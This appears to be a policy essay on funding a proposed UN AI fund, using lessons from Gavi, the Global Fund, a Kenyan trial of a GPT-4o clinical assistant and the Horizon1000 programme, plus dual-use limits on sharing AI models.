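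If the bonds pay for AI chips that last five years, donors will have paid $500 million and will still owe $1.5 billion when the chips need replacing. A five-year pledge would match the life of the chips, but it would raise only $445 million from $500 million of payments, so donors might as well pay directly. Delay also does less harm than it does with vaccines. A country that puts off buying computing power loses some time, but it can probably buy the same performance for less a year later.

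Bonds for AI hardware would need a shorter horizon than vaccine bonds, not the much longer one Guterres argues for. His argument works better for power lines, fibre-optic cables and buildings, which last for decades and which tier 0 countries need before they can use a data centre. Even for these, 20-year bonds would fit badly with a fund that plans to finish in two to four years, because somebody would have to collect the pledges and repay investors long after it had closed. To allow for this, Guterres suggests that a separate body could handle the bond money.

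### Design rules from nine older funds

Velasco and colleagues looked for lessons in nine existing funds: three in health, including Gavi and the Global Fund, four for climate and the environment, one for infrastructure, and the UN Technology Bank, which helps the least developed countries build scientific and technical capacity. They draw five principles from the comparison:

- Independent experts should review proposals, and no contributor should hold more than 20% of the votes.
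- Donors should replenish the fund every three to five years, and it should keep a reserve that covers 12 months of spending.
- The fund should use a small set of indicators and revise them as evidence comes in.
- Countries should write their own investment cases, so that outside money speeds up national plans and does not replace domestic effort.
- Financial reporting should be in real time, with random audits, protection for whistleblowers and rules on conflicts of interest.

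For compute, the paper adds a 25% cap on any one vendor. It describes its framework as a set of hypotheses and says that the framework's application to AI "remains untested".

That caution is justified, because their own ratings of the nine funds are mixed. They find "donor dominance" at the Global Fund and an imbalance of power in favour of donors at Gavi, yet these are among the funds that have raised the most money. They rate the Adaptation Fund and the UN Technology Bank higher for balanced representation, but the first has raised $923 million in total and the second runs on about $40 million a year. Perhaps donors give more when they keep control. Nine very different funds cannot settle the question, but they offer little evidence that fairer voting leads to a bigger budget.

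The UN Technology Bank may be the most relevant of the nine, since its purpose is closest to that of the UN's proposed AI fund. Velasco and colleagues report that the bank relied too heavily on voluntary contributions, paid out money irregularly and had vague indicators. The AI fund would also rely on voluntary contributions.

Some of the numbers would also need to change. A 12-month reserve makes sense for a permanent institution, but a fund meant to spend all its money in two years would have to leave half of it idle. The vendor cap would be workable for cloud services, where several large companies compete, but much harder to apply to AI chips, because Nvidia dominates that market.

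### Could companies capture the fund?

Velasco and colleagues identify two ways such funds go wrong. One is capture by profit-seeking companies. As an example, they argue that information about prices at Gavi stayed secret because the pharmaceutical industry had seats on its board. They cite no source for this, and simple capture looks unlikely, since vaccine makers hold only two of the 28 seats and the firms behind one seat compete with those behind the other. MSF's complaint that Gavi agreed to a price without knowing the manufacturers' costs is better documented, but a company can keep its costs secret without a seat on the board.

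They also cite COVAX, the COVID-19 vaccine scheme. In the first year of vaccination, more than 80% of the Pfizer-BioNTech doses went through direct deals with rich countries. This is stronger evidence, but of a different problem, which is that rich governments bought early and in bulk. A different board at COVAX could not have stopped them. An AI fund that tried to buy chips during a shortage would face the same competition, whatever its voting rules.

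The risk of capture is still greater for an AI fund than for the health funds. Governments provide nearly all of the Global Fund's money, so it can bargain with drug companies without depending on them for income. Guterres hopes technology companies will donate to the AI fund, and some of them would also be its suppliers. He also suggests companies could supply services cheaply, without making a profit, and gain new markets and skilled recruits in return. A ministry that builds its systems around free cloud credits may find it expensive to switch providers when they run out. Open bidding, published contracts and a requirement that countries can move their data and software to another provider would address this more directly than a cap on votes.

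### What happens when a donor leaves

The other danger is dependence on a few donors. Velasco and colleagues point out that 50 donors supplied 92% of the money in the Global Fund's seventh replenishment, which covered 2023–2025. This figure alone does not show a dangerous dependence, because a fund with 50 donors of similar size could lose any one of them without much harm. The risk depends on how much the largest donors give.

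The United States has put pressure on Gavi by withholding $300 million a year, about 11% of what Gavi has recently paid out annually. It lost its board seat, but that did not restore the funding. A 20% cap on each donor's votes would have made no difference, because the five seats for donor governments together make up less than a fifth of the board.

The Global Fund had similar trouble, raising 70% of what it had asked for in its latest round after already cutting country budgets by 11% in the middle of a grant cycle. A small AI centre that had hired engineers and signed a cloud contract would struggle with a cut like that. The surest protection is to promise countries only money that donors have already paid, even if that means starting with fewer countries.

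American support for a UN fund looks doubtful. In September 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A government that objects to a UN role in regulating AI may also be slow to pay for a UN fund, although Kratsios was speaking at a meeting on AI risk, and paying for training and computers is different from regulation.

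### Where the fund stands in December 2026

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Guterres set a target of $3 billion, the top of his original range. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue and that the spread of AI would benefit the companies too, according to UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026). On 6 July, he told governments in Geneva that he would "shortly submit" recommendations for the fund to the General Assembly. On 17 July, he again promised them "soon" in his Shanghai speech, published in the United Nations' *Technology that will shape the future of humanity* (2026).

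Governments have so far made only a limited commitment. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, they asked Guterres for financing options to consider, but did not agree to create a fund or pay into one. The United Nations' page tracking this part of the Compact, *Objective 5.9*, lists one milestone, the submission of his 2025 report, and marks it completed. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) count the fund among the initiatives that the next Secretary-General will need to build on. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so much of the fundraising will probably fall to his successor.

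An existing UN fund for digital cooperation had $3.1 million available at the end of 2025, down from $4.4 million a year earlier, according to the UNDP Multi-Partner Trust Fund Office's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2026). Guterres's target for the AI fund is almost a thousand times as large. Governments have more readily offered support that costs them less. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN network that will share knowledge and training in AI.

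Other initiatives are also seeking money. African leaders proposed a $60 billion AI fund in April 2025, though Guterres warned that several recent announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. Governments, philanthropies and technology companies launched Current AI in Paris in February 2025 with $400 million. It supports datasets and open-source tools that anyone can use, so it does not have to decide how much each country should get or judge whether a government has met its targets. The UN's proposed AI fund would pay for the electricity, computers and trained people that Tier 0 countries would still need to use these datasets and tools.

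## Making access useful and safe: local capacity and dual-use technology

Ho and colleagues have two doubts about their proposed Collaborative. One is that people in poor countries lack much more than access to AI, so the money might do more good in other development work. The other is that an institution that spreads powerful general-purpose systems might also spread dangerous ones. Gavi and the Global Fund have long dealt with the first problem but have almost no experience with the second.

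### Delivering a vaccine and using an AI system

Unlike a vaccine, which keeps protecting a child after the clinic closes, an AI assistant for nurses helps only while the clinic has electricity, a working computer, usable patient records and staff who can tell good advice from bad. The skills, infrastructure and institutions a country needs to use a technology make up its absorptive capacity. Ho and colleagues expect that building this capacity, including supporting local companies, would be expensive.

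Vaccines need some local capacity too, because someone has to keep them cold and find the children. Gavi has funded health systems since 2006, and this spending rose from $150 million in 2015 to more than $380 million in 2020, according to a draft strategy (Gavi, 2025). Yet in most of the countries Gavi supports, over 10% of newborns still miss the first dose of the basic vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough.

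The draft describes several weaknesses in this spending. Gavi's partners disagree about what the money should achieve, countries must go through several application processes, and Gavi has lacked a clear way to measure results. Some countries discovered gaps in their budgeting and purchasing only after they had moved off Gavi's support. Gavi expects its money for health systems to fall in 2026–2030, even as it offers more vaccines to more children.

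The Global Fund has also had trouble strengthening health systems. *Ambitions and realities*, a paper from a multi-country evaluation of the fund, distinguishes supporting a health system, which means adding inputs, from strengthening it, which means changing how it operates. In the 2017 and 2019 funding cycles, a high proportion of the fund's health-systems money went to support. The paper attributes this to the three-year grant cycle, unclear guidance, limited feedback on countries' requests and a constant need to fill gaps.

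An AI fund could easily repeat this. Buying laptops and cloud credits for a health ministry adds inputs, while getting its clinics to keep records that any software can read changes how the system works. Changing the system takes longer, and the UN's proposed AI fund would have only two to four years to show progress. Money reserved for AI could also fragment services. *System-wide investments generate health and enhance HIV, TB and malaria control*, a study of Malawi, notes that disease-specific programmes often fragmented care and strained weak health systems, and that most money for strengthening those systems is still tied to particular diseases.

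### A trial in Kenyan clinics

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) tested an AI assistant in ordinary clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the assistant. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, read the officers' notes during each visit and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice. Almost 9,700 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi enrolled between April and July 2025.

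The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, an unplanned move to hospital or emergency care, and a missed diagnosis. It occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimated effect of the assistant was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore did not show that the assistant improved patients' outcomes, although the odds that an officer recorded an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high with it.

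The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Rare cases would also barely change a 14-day average. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, for example, a clinical officer credits the tool with helping her catch an infant's heart defect.

Doctors reviewed 1,000 cases in which the assistant had shown a red signal, and rated its advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of cases, and the doctors considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 72%. GPT-4o is an old model by now and newer ones would probably give better advice, but better advice alone will not make busy clinicians act on it.

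These clinics were also unusually well prepared. Penda Health, the private company that runs them, had built automatic reminders into its electronic records before it tried AI, and regularly audits its clinicians' work. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), an earlier study of Penda's clinics, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that clinics with lower standards might gain more. That is plausible for clinics that already have computers and electronic records, but clinics that keep notes on paper could not use this assistant.

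### Horizon1000 and the cost of waiting

In January 2026, the Gates Foundation and OpenAI began a much larger attempt. They committed $50 million in funding, technology and technical help to bring AI to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda, according to OpenAI's *Horizon 1000* (2026). The tools are meant to guide health workers through complex guidelines and reduce their paperwork. OpenAI promises to judge the programme by whether care improves, but no results appear to be public yet.

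The budget works out at $50,000 a clinic. In the Kenyan trial, using the model cost $0.04 per patient, so a clinic with 15,000 visits a year would spend about $600 annually on it. Nearly all of the $50,000 could therefore go on computers, connections, training and technical support. This supports Ho and colleagues' first doubt, since access to the model is only a small part of the cost. An AI institution that copied only Gavi's purchasing would save money only on the smallest item in the budget.

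The $50 million for Horizon1000 might do more good if it were spent on vaccines. Gavi pays $2.00 a dose for the cheapest pneumococcal vaccine, so $50 million would buy 25 million doses. The comparison is rough, because delivering the doses costs extra and some of OpenAI's contribution is technology that could not pay for vaccines. But existing health programs are short of money. Gavi raised far less than it asked for in its last funding round, and *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* (Adegoke, 2026) points out that Horizon1000 started about a year after the Trump administration shut down the American aid agency USAID. The Gates Foundation has since promised at least $1 billion for AI tools over two years, but *Gates Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (Bishop, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Mark Suzman, says efficiencies from AI cannot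 make up for the billions that governments have cut from global health.

Bill Gates replies that waiting also does harm. If AI takes its normal course, he said in Rwanda in July, it will serve the customers who can pay, and "that would be a great injustice" (allAfrica's *Bill Gates Urges Early AI Rollout in Africa to Narrow Health Gap* (2026)). Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich OECD countries. Agweyu and colleagues also cite an estimate that 60% of deaths from treatable conditions in low- and middle-income countries occur among people who had already reached the health system. Better decisions in existing clinics could prevent many of these deaths.

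The history of HIV treatment partly supports Gates, since people who thought African health systems were too weak to deliver it were wrong. But doctors already knew that the drugs worked, and nobody has yet shown that AI assistants work in primary care. This is a reason to start now with trials in public and rural clinics, and to pay first for things that would be useful even if the assistants don't work well, such as electricity and electronic records.

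### Keeping control of a general-purpose system

General-purpose AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. A stolen vaccine dose may leave a child without one, but the thief cannot do much harm with it, whereas a model that advises a nurse may also be able to help a criminal write malware. Ho and colleagues worry about cyberweapons and dangerous chemicals in particular, because the victims may live anywhere.

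A health fund has to check that its products arrive and that nobody pockets the money. An AI fund would also have to think about what people do with the product afterwards, and how much it can do about that depends on what it hands over. *Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States might share AI's benefits, lists ways to limit the risk. A provider can offer a model built for one task, supply a version one to three generations old, filter its answers or slow it down. The greatest difference is between hosted access, where the model stays on the provider's computers, and released weights:

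| What a country receives | What the provider can still do | What the country gains |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access to a general-purpose model | Monitor use, filter answers, end access | Strong abilities without its own hardware |
| Hosted access to a model for one task, such as reading X-rays | The same, with less to watch for | A useful tool with few dangerous uses |
| Time on shared processors | Restrict the training of new models, end access | Freedom to run and adapt existing models |
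| Downloaded weights | Almost nothing | Lasting control, if it has the hardware |

Outside control of a service creates risks for the recipient. A government that cuts off the service during a diplomatic dispute could disrupt every clinic that relies on it, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on automated advice may erode clinicians' skills. Monitoring also lets a foreign company read what health workers type. In the Kenyan trial, Penda's system removed patients' names and contact details before the model processed the notes, and an international buyer could require the same.

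Much of this conflict disappears for everyday uses. An AI assistant for nurses rarely needs the newest model, and withholding an older one protects nobody if an open-weight model is as good. Dennis and colleagues sensibly recommend starting with forms of sharing that carry little security risk. The hard cases are frontier systems with no open-weight equivalent, which matter most for Ho and colleagues' second aim.

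### Access as a reward

The Collaborative would also aim to use access to make AI safer. Countries could join and use its technology if they agreed, for example, to regulate AI more strictly or limit its military use. Members might also feel less pressure to race, since falling behind would harm them less. Experts could study new threats early and use the Collaborative's systems to repair weaknesses in power grids and other vital infrastructure. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a system strong enough for this work would be especially dangerous if misused. They suggest the Collaborative might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, or admit only those that join the safety agreement.

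The nuclear fuel bank is a useful second model because Gavi and the Global Fund do not show how to guard a dangerous technology. The International Atomic Energy Agency keeps a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. A country whose normal supply fails can buy reactor fuel from the reserve if it accepts the agency's inspections. It then has less reason to build its own enrichment plant, which could also make material for bombs.

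Hosted access to AI resembles nuclear fuel, since a country uses it up and has to come back for more. Releasing the weights would be more like handing over the enrichment plant, except that anyone can also copy the weights. The comparison is weaker when it comes to monitoring use, because inspectors can weigh uranium, but a provider that sees a request to find flaws in software can't easily tell whether it comes from a defender or an attacker.

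*Sharing the AI Windfall* extends the idea of a reward by treating benefit sharing as a bargaining tool for the American government. It draws on Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", a proposal for a coalition of states that would regulate AI at home and stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Members would share benefits to compensate one another for the burden of regulating. The essay distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, which means giving another state abilities that change the balance of power between the two. It argues that ordinary benefits might not persuade China, for instance, to stop developing the most advanced systems.

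The essay identifies credibility as a key difficulty, because other governments will give something up only if they believe the United States will keep its side of the deal. It suggests treaties, small reversible steps and assets held in escrow to reassure them. The American decision to withhold Gavi's money will not help its credibility. Hosted access is safer to share because the provider can withdraw it, but that also makes a promise of access less valuable. Open-weight models reduce its value further. If a Chinese company releases something nearly as good a few months later, a government has little reason to accept inspections in return for access now.

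### Selecting by need or by conduct

The two aims also call for different members. Under the rules of Gavi and the Global Fund, a country generally qualifies because its people need help, however badly its government behaves, but a safety regime has to select members by their conduct. A low-income country under military rule, with few nurses and a government that uses AI to track its opponents, would have a strong claim on a health fund but might fail every test for membership of a safety regime.

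A well-meaning government could also fail to meet safety standards because it has no officials who can write or enforce AI rules. Ho and colleagues propose a separate body to help governments meet these standards, which would address inability but not bad intentions. The countries a safety regime most needs to persuade are those that could build dangerous systems themselves, and they are seldom the poorest. If a single budget had to both help the poorest countries and persuade others to join, the money would tend to go to countries with more bargaining power.

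*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by the University of Oxford, tries to serve both aims by combining redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity-building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It includes safety in its definition of benefit sharing, so handing out a dangerous system would not count. This definition is more helpful for deciding what to share than whom to share it with. One workable approach would be to offer low-risk tools and training according to need, regardless of a country's foreign or military policy, and to reserve frontier access for countries that accept safety rules. Even the low-risk tools would need some limits, since a government can use ordinary speech or face recognition against its own citizens.

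*Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), which came out of a workshop in Oxford, recommends that developing countries lead a review of the good and harm AI does there after it is deployed. It lists disinformation and biometric surveillance among the neglected harms. It also borrows from global health the patent pool, through which several owners license their inventions together. Pools helped to spread medicines because a competent manufacturer with a licence could make the drug. They would probably do less for AI, because companies protect their best models mainly by keeping the weights secret.

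### Barriers that money does not remove

Wiaterek and Snoeij, who both contributed to the Oxford framework, were more pessimistic in an earlier paper, *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (2025). They argue that governments restrict AI because they see it as a matter of national security, and that the private companies that control it see little profit and much regulatory risk in poorer countries. They also cite weak local capacity and the lack of shared rules as obstacles. They think sharing is on course to reinforce the power of the United States and China, and they look to countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, to demand better terms.

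Their criticism applies only indirectly to the Gavi model. They say that benefit sharing in global health has tended to fall short on equity, but their example is a different arrangement, in which countries provide genetic material for research and seldom receive the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. Gavi's record on childhood vaccines is much better. Their argument about security is stronger. Vaccine makers were willing to sell to Gavi once the price and quantity were right, and their governments had little reason to object. An AI fund could have the money and a willing seller but still be unable to buy advanced chips or access to frontier AI because the seller's government refused permission.
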